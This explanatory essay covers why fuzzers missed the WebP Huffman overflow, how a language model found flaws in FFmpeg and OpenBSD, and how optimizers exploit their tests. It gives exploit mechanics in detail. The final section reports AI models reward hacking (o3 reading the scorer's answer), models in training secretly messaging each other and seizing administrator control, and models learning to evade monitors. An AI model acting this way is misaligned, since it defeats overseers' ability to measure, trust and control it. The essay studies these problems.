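WebP allows codes of up to 15 bits, for which a single table would need 32,768 entries. libwebp instead uses a first table of 256 entries for the first eight bits. If a code is longer, its entry in that table points to a smaller second table for the remaining bits. The total table size therefore depends on the code lengths in the file.

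In the simplest case, an image needs five such sets of tables, which libwebp builds one after another in the same block of memory. The first is for green values and for instructions to copy earlier pixels. The next three are for red, blue and transparency, and the fifth is for the distances used in copying. libwebp reserves the memory in advance, using the largest possible size of each:

```text
654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries
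```

Google's developers calculated these limits with a program called `enough`, written by Mark Adler. Hawkes checked the last limit by going through every valid code for the 40 distance symbols, and none needed more than 410 entries.

### How the fifth table became too large

The limits are correct only for valid codes. libwebp did check validity, but as Geiger and Lesiński (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden WebP vulnerability*, explain, it wrote the table first. In outline:

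```c
write_table(buffer, lengths);
if (!complete(lengths))
    return ERROR;
```

An incomplete code can take up more room than any complete one because of how libwebp sizes second-level tables. It keeps doubling a table's size until the remaining codes can fill it, up to a maximum of 128 entries. If too few codes remain, the table grows to 128 entries.

This happens in the file Hawkes used to reproduce the flaw. In its fifth code, five short codewords fill 248 of the 256 first-level entries, and the other eight entries each point to a second-level table. Seven of these tables have 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 16 entries. The 16 codewords left for the eighth table could fill only 86 entries, so libwebp makes it 128 entries long. The total is 256 + 30 + 128 = 414 entries, four more than the limit.

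Those four entries would fit in the buffer if the earlier tables had left some room, so the file starts with four valid codes whose tables are as large as possible. The fifth code's table then runs past the end of the buffer, and the validity check rejects the image just after the overflow.

The real attack worked slightly differently. *Researching BLASTPASS* gives the table sizes from the sample that Apple sent to Google, which became public in December 2023. This sample used a feature that stores recent colors, which raised the limit for the first table to 718.

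| Table | Limit in Hawkes's file | Size in Hawkes's file | Limit in the attack file | Size in the attack file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Green and copying | 654 | 654 | 718 | 716 |
| Red | 630 | 630 | 630 | 628 |
| Blue | 630 | 630 | 630 | 628 |
| Transparency | 630 | 630 | 630 | 628 |
| Distance | 410 | 414 | 410 | 526 |
| Total | 2,954 | 2,958 | 3,018 | 3,126 |

The attackers' first four tables were a little below the maximum size, but their fifth was 116 entries too large. The first four tables therefore do not have to reach the maximum, as long as the fifth is large enough to make up for the shortfall.

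Beer found that the compressed picture took up only 1,052 bytes of the attack image, nearly all of them Huffman tables. This data made libwebp write one four-byte value, over which the attackers had little control, 88 bytes past the end of the memory block. Most of the 5.5 MB file served to arrange the phone's memory so that this write would let the attackers run their own code.

Google's patch, copied in AlmaLinux's *Add patch for CVE-2023-4863*, first goes through the lengths once without writing anything. It builds the table only if the lengths are valid, after reserving more memory if necessary. The related compression library Brotli was never vulnerable to this flaw because it already checked the lengths before building its table.

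### Why near misses look ordinary

Coverage barely helps a fuzzer reach this state. If a mutation enlarges the first table from 600 entries to the maximum of 654, the decoder still produces a picture and runs the same code, perhaps repeating some loops a few more times. The fuzzer therefore has no basis for ranking this image above the old one. If a mutation makes the fifth code incomplete but its table still fits, libwebp rejects the file as it would any other damaged image.

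Tools that use comparisons, such as CmpLog and laf-intel's compiler passes, don't help much either, because libwebp never compared the table's size with the space left in the buffer. That missing comparison is part of the flaw, and it is also the one these tools would have needed to find it.

Mutations are also likely to destroy progress. The lengths in the file are compressed with another Huffman code, so changing one bit can alter how the decoder reads everything after it. If a fuzzer happened to produce two very large tables, later mutations would probably damage them before one enlarged the third.

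SRLabs estimates that a fuzzer would have to guess very specific values for about 20 bytes. Twenty bytes have 256²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴⁸. At 10,000 tries a second, a fuzzer would need about 5 × 10³⁶ years on average to find one particular combination.

The figure of 10⁴⁸ exaggerates the difficulty because many different files trigger the flaw. Hawkes found some that cause writes as far as 400 bytes past the end of the buffer. But even if 10¹⁸ of the combinations worked, blind guessing at the same speed would take about 5 billion billion years.

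### The SRLabs experiment

After the flaw became public, a lead developer of AFL++ who worked at the security company SRLabs tested whether the fuzzer could find it. He used the last vulnerable version of libwebp and its decoding program, `dwebp`, which was known to crash on a suitable file, so a poor harness could not explain a failure.

To save time, SRLabs added coverage tracking only to functions that run on the way to the crash. It estimates that reaching the same conclusion without this step would have taken about a year on one processor core. The seeds were five ordinary WebP files.

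The published commands start 16 copies of AFL++, although the text mentions eight sessions. One copy used AddressSanitizer, two used CmpLog, and one used laf-intel's split comparisons. Two others recorded more than single edges, with one also tracking which functions had called the current one and the other tracking sequences of eight steps. The rest differed in how they chose seeds and mutations.

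None of them found a crash in three days. SRLabs then added a seed that already had two-thirds of the necessary tables in place. AFL++ found the flaw from this seed, but still needed about 40 hours.

The first version of the article reported that AFL++ found the flaw without such help. SRLabs later corrected this, explaining that someone had accidentally included a partly corrupted file among the seeds. That file gave the fuzzer much of what it needed to find the flaw.

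The experiment's published list of functions with coverage tracking omits those that build the Huffman tables. If SRLabs used exactly this list, the fuzzers received little or no feedback from the faulty code. OSS-Fuzz did track that code and also missed the flaw, so the omission was probably not the reason the fuzzers missed it, but it still weakens the three-day run as evidence of what coverage can do.

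SRLabs criticizes how OSS-Fuzz handles its corpus, though it does not blame the service for missing the flaw. OSS-Fuzz uses libFuzzer to merge the results of separate runs, and libFuzzer distinguishes fewer kinds of coverage than AFL++. According to SRLabs, each merge loses 10 to 20 percent of the coverage that AFL++ finds. Short sessions also leave AFL++ little time to fuzz after it has measured a large corpus.

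### Code review and symbolic execution

Hawkes suspects that the attackers found the flaw by reading the code, though he infers this from the nature of the flaw and had no direct evidence of how they worked. A reviewer would see libwebp reserve a fixed amount of memory and then write to it without checking the bounds. The reviewer would naturally ask why this was safe, and a persistent one might eventually discover that it was not. Hawkes thinks most reviewers would have given up before reaching the answer.

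Hawkes's own reconstruction took a lot of reasoning and about three full working days, even though the patch had shown him where to look and a researcher known as mistymntncop had written a tool that put any chosen code lengths into a valid image. Hawkes first changed the lengths by hand, then generated them at random in patterns that favored large tables. The random search produced valid codes, but all their tables fit in the buffer. Adler's program let him fill the buffer exactly, but his check of every valid distance code ruled out overflowing it that way. He then tried an invalid code in the last table, because the function wrote the table's entries before the final check.

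Soon after the patch, Google released a fuzzer specifically for libwebp's Huffman code. Hawkes adapted it to the vulnerable version and ran it for a while, but even with this narrower target it did not find the flaw.

Hawkes and SRLabs differ on whether symbolic execution could have found the flaw. Hawkes is confident that ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing and CmpLog could not reach it without an extremely lucky seed, but allows that newer symbolic tools such as TritonDSE might. SRLabs states that tools combining real runs with a constraint solver cannot find such flaws. It thinks only formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a program never makes a memory error, would probably have revealed the WebP flaw, though formal verification is hard to set up.

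Neither of them tested the question. SRLabs left symbolic tools and libFuzzer's value profile out of its experiment to keep the article simple. The main obstacle for a solver would again be the number of paths, since the lengths in the file determine how often the table-building loops run and which branches they take. A tester who already suspected the fifth table could make the problem much smaller by treating only that table's 40 lengths as unknown and asking the solver for a table of more than 410 entries.

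## The flaws a language model found in FFmpeg and OpenBSD in 2026

Hawkes thought that most people reviewing libwebp would give up before they found its flaw. A language model can repeat such a review hundreds of times, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic used one to look for flaws in widely used software. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail two flaws the model found. One is in FFmpeg, a library for decoding video and sound, and the other had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

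### A video frame with 65,536 slices

The FFmpeg flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups runs of macroblocks into slices. To smooth the borders between macroblocks, the decoder sometimes uses pixels from a neighboring macroblock, but only if the neighbor belongs to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock. Simplified, the code is:

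```c
uint16_t table[HEIGHT * (WIDTH + 1)];
memset(table, -1, sizeof table);

int slice = ++slices_so_far;

if (table[neighbor] == slice)
    use_pixels(neighbor);
```

The second line sets every byte of the table to 255, so each 16-bit entry starts as 65,535, which marks a position that belongs to no slice. Each row has one spare entry that keeps this value after the decoder fills in the rest. When the decoder checks for a neighbor past the left edge of the frame, it reads 65,535 from a spare entry and normally treats the neighbor as unavailable.

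The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536. Slice 65,535 then matches the spare entries, and the decoder uses a nonexistent neighbor. The decoder then writes to an address 88 bytes before the start of a memory block, according to Carlini's repair in FFmpeg's *Commit graph* (2026). The repaired decoder rejects slice numbers of 65,535 and above.

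FFmpeg's programmers introduced the marker in 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 turned the mismatch into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

### Why coverage gave no direction

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. This is less testing than it sounds, because a fuzzer that makes 10,000 runs a second and reaches the line once per run would need less than nine minutes, and a video decoder may run such a line many times per frame. Still, OSS-Fuzz does fuzz this decoder. Niedermayer's change to FFmpeg's harness, in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer*, cites a test case from OSS-Fuzz's H.264 fuzzer.

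Running the line more often would not have helped much. Neighbors in the same slice match all the time in ordinary video, so the false match takes an edge that the fuzzer has already recorded. To reach the false match, the fuzzer has to keep adding slices, but AFL's hit counts guide it to do so only at first. The code that starts a slice runs once per slice, so AFL saves a file when its slice count reaches a higher bucket. The last bucket starts at 128, which is 0.2 percent of the slices required, so the hit count does not distinguish a frame with 60,000 slices from one with 128.

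The one-byte counter makes this worse by wrapping around, so a frame with 300 slices registers as 44 and one with 65,536 registers as zero. All of this is inferred from AFL's documentation (AFL++'s *Technical Details*), not from an experiment on FFmpeg. AFL might also save a file with more slices, but for a reason unrelated to the slice count.

Limits on time and size probably hindered fuzzing too. AFL sets its time limit at five times a seed's normal running time, rounded up to a multiple of 20 milliseconds. If a small video takes 4 milliseconds, its altered copies get 20, and FFmpeg would have to decode more than 3 million slices a second to get through 65,536 in that time. The instructions in FFmpeg's decoder harness, *target_dec_fuzzer.c*, suggest inputs of at most 100,000 bytes. That leaves about one and a half bytes per slice, too few even for the slice's header. OSS-Fuzz may use a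 different limit, and AFL's own limit of 1 MB would leave 16 bytes per slice, which may be enough.

The harness also limits frames to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. A frame of that size has 256 × 256 = 65,536 macroblocks, exactly the number of slices in the attack. The limit still allows the flaw to be triggered, but a fuzzer would have to generate a frame of the maximum size and put each macroblock in its own slice.

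Redqueen's method of copying a compared value into the input does not apply here. The decoder compares the slice number with 65,535, but it gets the slice number by counting, so the file contains no copy to overwrite. Morales's value coverage fits the problem better. If a tester had put the slice count into buckets that double in width, the fuzzer would have had nine more steps between 128 and 65,536. It would also have needed looser limits on time and size, and someone would have had to choose the slice count as a value to track.

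### One number on both sides of a limit

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that many internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Originally, a receiver could acknowledge data only up to the first gap, so the sender might have to resend everything after it. Selective acknowledgment (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver also report ranges of data it has received beyond that gap. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

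The sending computer keeps a list of holes, the ranges of bytes that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then has one hole, from 11 to 14. When another acknowledgment arrives, OpenBSD deletes or shrinks the holes it covers. If the acknowledged range starts beyond everything acknowledged before, OpenBSD adds a new hole at the end of the list.

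OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This was normally harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 had the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. A second error was in the code for adding a hole, which attached the new hole to the last one in the list. If the same acknowledgment had just deleted the only hole, the code had nothing to attach the new one to, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

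No ordinary acknowledgment can do both. To delete the hole in the example, the range has to start at or before byte 11, and to add a new one, it has to start after byte 20. But TCP's byte numbers have only 32 bits and start again from zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD therefore compares them by subtraction:

```c
#define BEFORE(a, b)  ((int)((a) - (b)) < 0)
```

This gives the right answer as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in real traffic. The code did not check the start of the range, so an attacker could set it about 2³¹ away, such as at 2,147,483,666.

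| Comparison | Difference as a signed 32-bit number | OpenBSD's conclusion |
|---|---:|---|
| Start with 11 | −2,147,483,641 | The start is before byte 11 |
| 20 with start | −2,147,483,646 | The start is after byte 20 |

In the first row, the true difference is 2,147,483,655. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, so the result wraps around to a negative number. OpenBSD deletes the hole, tries to add another, and crashes. An attacker can repeat this from anywhere on the internet against any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections.

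OpenBSD (2026) published the patch on March 25. It makes the kernel ignore ranges that start too early and check that a last hole exists before attaching anything to it. A comment at this point in the old code described the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL", meaning not empty.

### Whether a fuzzer could have found the OpenBSD flaw

This flaw should not be counted as a failure of fuzzing without evidence that anyone had fuzzed the SACK code. syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels, has found flaws in OpenBSD's network code, including a stack overflow in the handling of broadcast packets. Its published list of OpenBSD bugs contains none in SACK, but syzkaller may never have run this code with a suitable connection open.

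The right number may be easier to guess than it looks. In the example above, exactly ten starting values satisfy both comparisons, as many as there are bytes from 11 to 20, though other checks may exclude some of them. If the hole began 65,535 bytes before the highest acknowledged byte, 65,536 values would work, or one in 65,536 of all possible values. A fuzzer making 10,000 tries a second would hit one in about seven seconds on average, provided everything else in the packet was right.

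The harder part would be writing the harness, which would have to open a TCP connection, get the kernel to send data, acknowledge the data in a way that leaves exactly one hole, and only then let the fuzzer choose the next acknowledgment. Detecting the flaw would be easy, since a kernel crash is obvious.

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and OpenBSD classed the patch as a reliability fix. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura calls the flaw impressive but doubts that it ever caused a crash in practice.

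### How the model searched

Anthropic's researchers used the same procedure for both projects. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started the model as an agent that could run commands there, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, formed a hypothesis about a flaw, and ran the program to test it, adding debugging output if necessary. It then either reported a flaw with a working demonstration or stated that it had found nothing.

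The researchers assign each agent a different file so that the agents don't find the same bug hundreds of times. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses data from the internet may get a 5. At the end, another copy of the model reads each report and filters out minor problems.

Like fuzzing, this involves many attempts, most of which fail, and uses AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. The sanitizer is important because a language model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. All 112 Firefox bug reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned out to be real. Where no sanitizer applies, a person may have to judge whether the model is right.

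A fuzzer alters a saved input and records which code runs, while the model can start from an inconsistency in the code and work backward to an input. Finding the FFmpeg flaw required recognizing that a table of 16-bit numbers holds values from a 32-bit counter, and that the counter can reach the number used as the "no slice" marker. Building a frame with enough slices to reach that number also took knowledge of H.264. Running the file and reading the sanitizer's report required no understanding of the flaw.

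The OpenBSD flaw required more reasoning because each error seems harmless without the other. The missing check did no damage by itself, and the empty pointer seemed to be a condition that could not occur, as the comment in the code assumed. The model had to connect both errors with the way OpenBSD compares numbers. Calculating the starting value was then simple arithmetic.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities.

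These flaws were unknown until the model found them, so, unlike the XZ backdoor, they could not have been in its training data. But they are selected examples, so they don't show how many similar flaws the model missed.

### Seven thousand entry points

Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. It grades the worst crash a model can produce on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over which code runs next). Carlini and colleagues report a comparison in which each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects.

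Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at the first level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the first two levels combined and a handful at the third and fourth. It reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets.

Mythos Preview caused a crash at the lower levels in about 8.5 percent of its attempts, in projects that Google already fuzzes. This is strong evidence that fuzzing had missed many flaws, but weaker evidence about why. Many OSS-Fuzz harnesses reach little of the code, so some of the model's crashes may be in code that an ordinary fuzzer could have reached with a better harness. The comparison also included only language models, with no fuzzer run on the same budget as a baseline.

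### Finds that came through fuzzing harnesses

Some of the FFmpeg flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos Preview look much more like ordinary fuzzing results. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes an error in the decoder for the FastAudio sound format. A "fuzzed input" passed through FFmpeg's fuzzing harness for that format made the decoder write past the end of a memory block. FFmpeg's fix rejects packets that contain no complete block of sound, or so many blocks that the number of samples would overflow.

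Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* covers another sound decoder, which reads past the end of its input. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the crash, but the original report did not include its location in the code or its cause. The fix checks that the size of a data block is a multiple of the number of channels.

It is unclear whether a coverage-guided fuzzer produced these inputs or the model wrote them and passed them through the harness. A harness and a sanitizer can reveal a crash without anyone understanding its cause, and nothing in the second report suggests that the model understood the cause. For the slice flaw, by contrast, Carlini explains every step from the table to the bad write in the repair.

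Fuzzers were also still finding errors in FFmpeg that spring. The project's log lists ten repairs from March 6 to 16, 2026, around the time of Carlini's, for errors that OSS-Fuzz found. Another repair from those days fixed a crash in a decoder for AAC audio, which someone had reported through OSS-Fuzz. A leftover value of 240 made the decoder read entry 440 of a table with only 428 entries. The log lists CodeMender, Google's AI tool for repairing vulnerabilities, as co-author of the fix.

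DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, had already combined the two methods. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted, then tried to repair them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

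The finalists combined language models with fuzzers. A model can write seeds and input generators or suggest where to look, and the fuzzer can then try millions of variations. Driller used a constraint solver in a similar way in 2016, but a model can also help with formats and code that a solver cannot handle. The totals do not separate out the flaws that the fuzzers would have found without the models.

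### Results by November 2026

Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in a year by November 2, 2026, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

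That percentage may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious ones first. The confirmed total also includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that developers are unlikely to fix. Like ClusterFuzz, Anthropic has had trouble with duplicates. In November it lowered several totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were the same as others on its list.

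In a year, searches with language models evidently found a number of vulnerabilities equal to a substantial fraction of the 13,000 that OSS-Fuzz had found by May 2025, though the totals are only roughly comparable because they are counted differently.

The dashboard also lists flaws that a fuzzer would have trouble detecting even if it generated the right input. wolfSSL, an encryption library common in embedded devices, accepted a certain type of digital signature if both of its numbers were zero, so anyone could forge one. A fuzzer tries zeros early, but accepting a false signature does not cause a crash. Either the model or the person directing it has to supply the rule that the library should reject such a signature. Another listed flaw allowed logging in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator without a password.

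Another flaw in wolfSSL requires a message longer than 4 GB, which overflows a 32-bit count of its length and lets an attacker forge the authentication code that protects the message from tampering. Such a message is far too long for ordinary fuzzing and causes no memory error. Someone reading the source code can notice, without running it, that the count is too small.

Repairs have not kept pace with discovery. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. Its May update had already identified checking reports and preparing patches as the bottleneck. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to developers without an outside firm's review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

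Other people can find the same flaws before they are patched. Omkhar Arasaratnam used Claude to find an error in FFmpeg's decoder for the APV video format and reported it on May 20, 2026. Anthropic's own agents reported the same error on May 26, and FFmpeg fixed it on May 29. An attacker with a similar model might also have found it that month.

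## When optimizers exploit the tests they are given

People build fuzzers to find flaws, and Anthropic told its models to look for them. Other automatic searches find flaws by accident. An engineer sets up a search for a faster robot or a working program, and the search returns something that scores well only because the simulator or the scoring program has a bug. The search was not set up to find the bug, just as AFL was not set up to produce a JPEG image.

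### Accidents, opponents and guided search

Engineers mostly guard against accidents, such as a failed part or noise on a telephone line. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham call this programming Murphy's computer in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They use "Satan's computer" to mean a network that an opponent controls and that may give wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

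One of their examples is a large British bank whose cash machines had to keep working while its main computers were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that a machine could check it without contacting those computers. But nothing linked the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A criminal with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Ordinary wear would almost never do this, since the damage would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave everything else intact. Years of normal use could therefore fail to reveal the flaw.

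Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference with numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Inputs unrelated to the flaw would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, even at a billion a second, but an opponent who understands the program may find one.

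A coverage-guided fuzzer falls between blind guessing and an intelligent adversary. Blind guessing would practically never have produced Zalewski's JPEG images, but AFL produced them without any model of the format by saving each small step. The dialogue's security expert allows for this, saying that the adversary matters less than the optimization, meaning any force that systematically selects for unusual states. But guided search can still miss flaws that an adversary could find. Fuzzers missed the WebP flaw for years because no series of rewarded steps led to it.

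### Bugs that digital evolution exploited

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidates, scores them, and produces the next generation from the best. It works much like AFL, except that a score decides which candidates survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 cases in which such algorithms surprised the researchers running them. Lehman and colleagues chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such surprises can happen but not how often they do.

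GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

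In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a system that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and his work later helped establish the field of search-based software engineering.

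Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

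Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment.

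The test deleted fast mutants that looked fast and spared those that looked slow, so the survivors were increasingly fast mutants it could not detect, without any organism needing a plan to deceive it.

### Reward hacking in language models

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

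*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives examples from OpenAI's model o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. The program also turned off a step that the timer relied on, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

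METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. This implies a rate of about 30 percent on RE-Bench, where o3 hacked one task in every run. The most likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read RE-Bench's entire scoring function, but METR notes that its tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different. METR also looked for hacking differently. On HCAST, people checked runs that another model had flagged as suspicious, while on RE-Bench they inspected unusually high scores and then every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking.

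Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR tried several instructions on one task, with 20 runs each, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to hack in 80 percent of runs. The rate was the same when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70 percent when it asked o3 not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked o3 to use methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, the differences may be chance.

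GenProg had no information about what its users wanted beyond the tests, but o3 did. When METR asked whether the plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. METR also notes that a model receives no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so o3 presumably learned to hack in earlier training.

Rogero's overview for MIRI includes several measurements from 2026. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, adds a comparison of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

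| Model and test | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of MirrorCode | Attempts in which the model tried to hack | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3, tool-use benchmark | Exploits | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, same benchmark | Exploits | 13.9% |

These rates are not comparable across tests, because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ. The DeepSeek comparison is more informative because both models took the same test and R1-Zero is a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning. It suggests that this training increased hacking, though *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the comparison covers only one family of models. Rogero cites three studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more. One found that they generally do, except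 for OpenAI's GPT models. The second also found that they generally do, except for Claude, and the third found the opposite.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that most hacked more as the games became harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not stop it. When a model kept its memory between games, hacking tended to recur once it had started.

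Cheating can also make a test useless for measuring ability. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. METR measures ability by how long people need to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol's result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

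### The fuzzing loop and the training loop

Both loops generate attempts, run them and use the results to choose what to try next, but they differ in ways that matter for a safeguard.

| | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attempts | Random changes to saved inputs | A model that may have read the task and the test |
| What the loop favors | Inputs that run code in a new way | Attempts with high scores |
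| What it carries forward | A corpus of separate inputs | One model, altered after each batch |
| What happens to an exploit | The fuzzer reports it | Training makes it more likely |

AFL favors inputs that do something new, and it finds crashes only because some new behavior is faulty. Reinforcement learning directly favors exploits that raise the score. When Fioraldi and colleagues made AFL optimize for a single score, it covered less code and usually found fewer bugs. Although one exploit is enough to defeat a test, training may likewise settle on the first one that works and leave others undiscovered.

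Unlike a fuzzer's crash, which produces a report that people can use to fix the bug, an exploit in training can remain open for as long as nobody notices it. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in which models in training used an internal software management system to pass messages to one another, and later gained administrator control of it. This went on for more than two months, until it caused a system crash in early July 2026. OpenAI removed the access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

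METR suggests using a monitor to detect exploits in training and then fixing the scoring program, somewhat as developers fix the bugs a fuzzer finds. It is easier to give a low score to any hack the monitor catches, but METR warns that this also rewards hacks the monitor misses. It cites experiments in which models trained under strong pressure learned to evade the monitor. Ofria's first two tests failed in the same way. Fixing every loophole is a lot of work, however, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) refers to reports that developers find new ones faster than they can filter or repair them.

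### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on an exploit in each attempt. It has a 63 percent chance of finding the exploit within a million attempts and a 95 percent chance within 3 million, the same odds as a blind fuzzer looking for an equally rare bug. Unlike a model that learns from its hits, the fuzzer is no more likely to find the bug again after finding it once.

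Suppose that each success doubles the odds of the exploit and that nothing else changes them. The first success takes a million attempts on average, the second 500,000, the third 250,000, and so on. After 20 successes, which take about 2 million attempts in total, the model uses the exploit in about half its attempts. Without reinforcement, 20 successes would take 20 million attempts on average, and the exploit would still be a one-in-a-million event. Real training is less regular, because learning from other attempts can also raise or lower the odds of the exploit.

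Deng and colleagues studied the process in 325 training runs with two small models. The models made more than 19.3 million attempts at programming problems, about 59,000 per run. The researchers deliberately included loopholes. In one setup, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but did not show it the function. The model could write its own `run_tests()`, and the scoring program would run that function and accept its result. An attempt earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or the model's own.

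The training method adjusts each score relative to the others for the same problem by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and all of them compile, but only one, a hack, passes. The average is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.73, so the hack gets (3.5 − 0.69) / 0.73, or about +3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. If seven honest solutions had also passed, the hack would get only +1, the same as each of them. Training therefore favors a hack most strongly on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

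This may explain why training that began with easy problems led to widespread hacking earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order put the hard problems late and close together, when correct solutions were too rare to compete with hacks.

Making more attempts per problem can also make hacking start earlier. If one attempt in a hundred is a hack, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. But the initial rate alone did not predict when hacking would take over. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a 50 percent hacking rate, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results.

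Rare behavior could also overtake common behavior. In another setup, the instructions included some example tests. At first, many attempts passed the examples with an incorrect program and far fewer contained a list of the expected answers, but the lists eventually dominated training.

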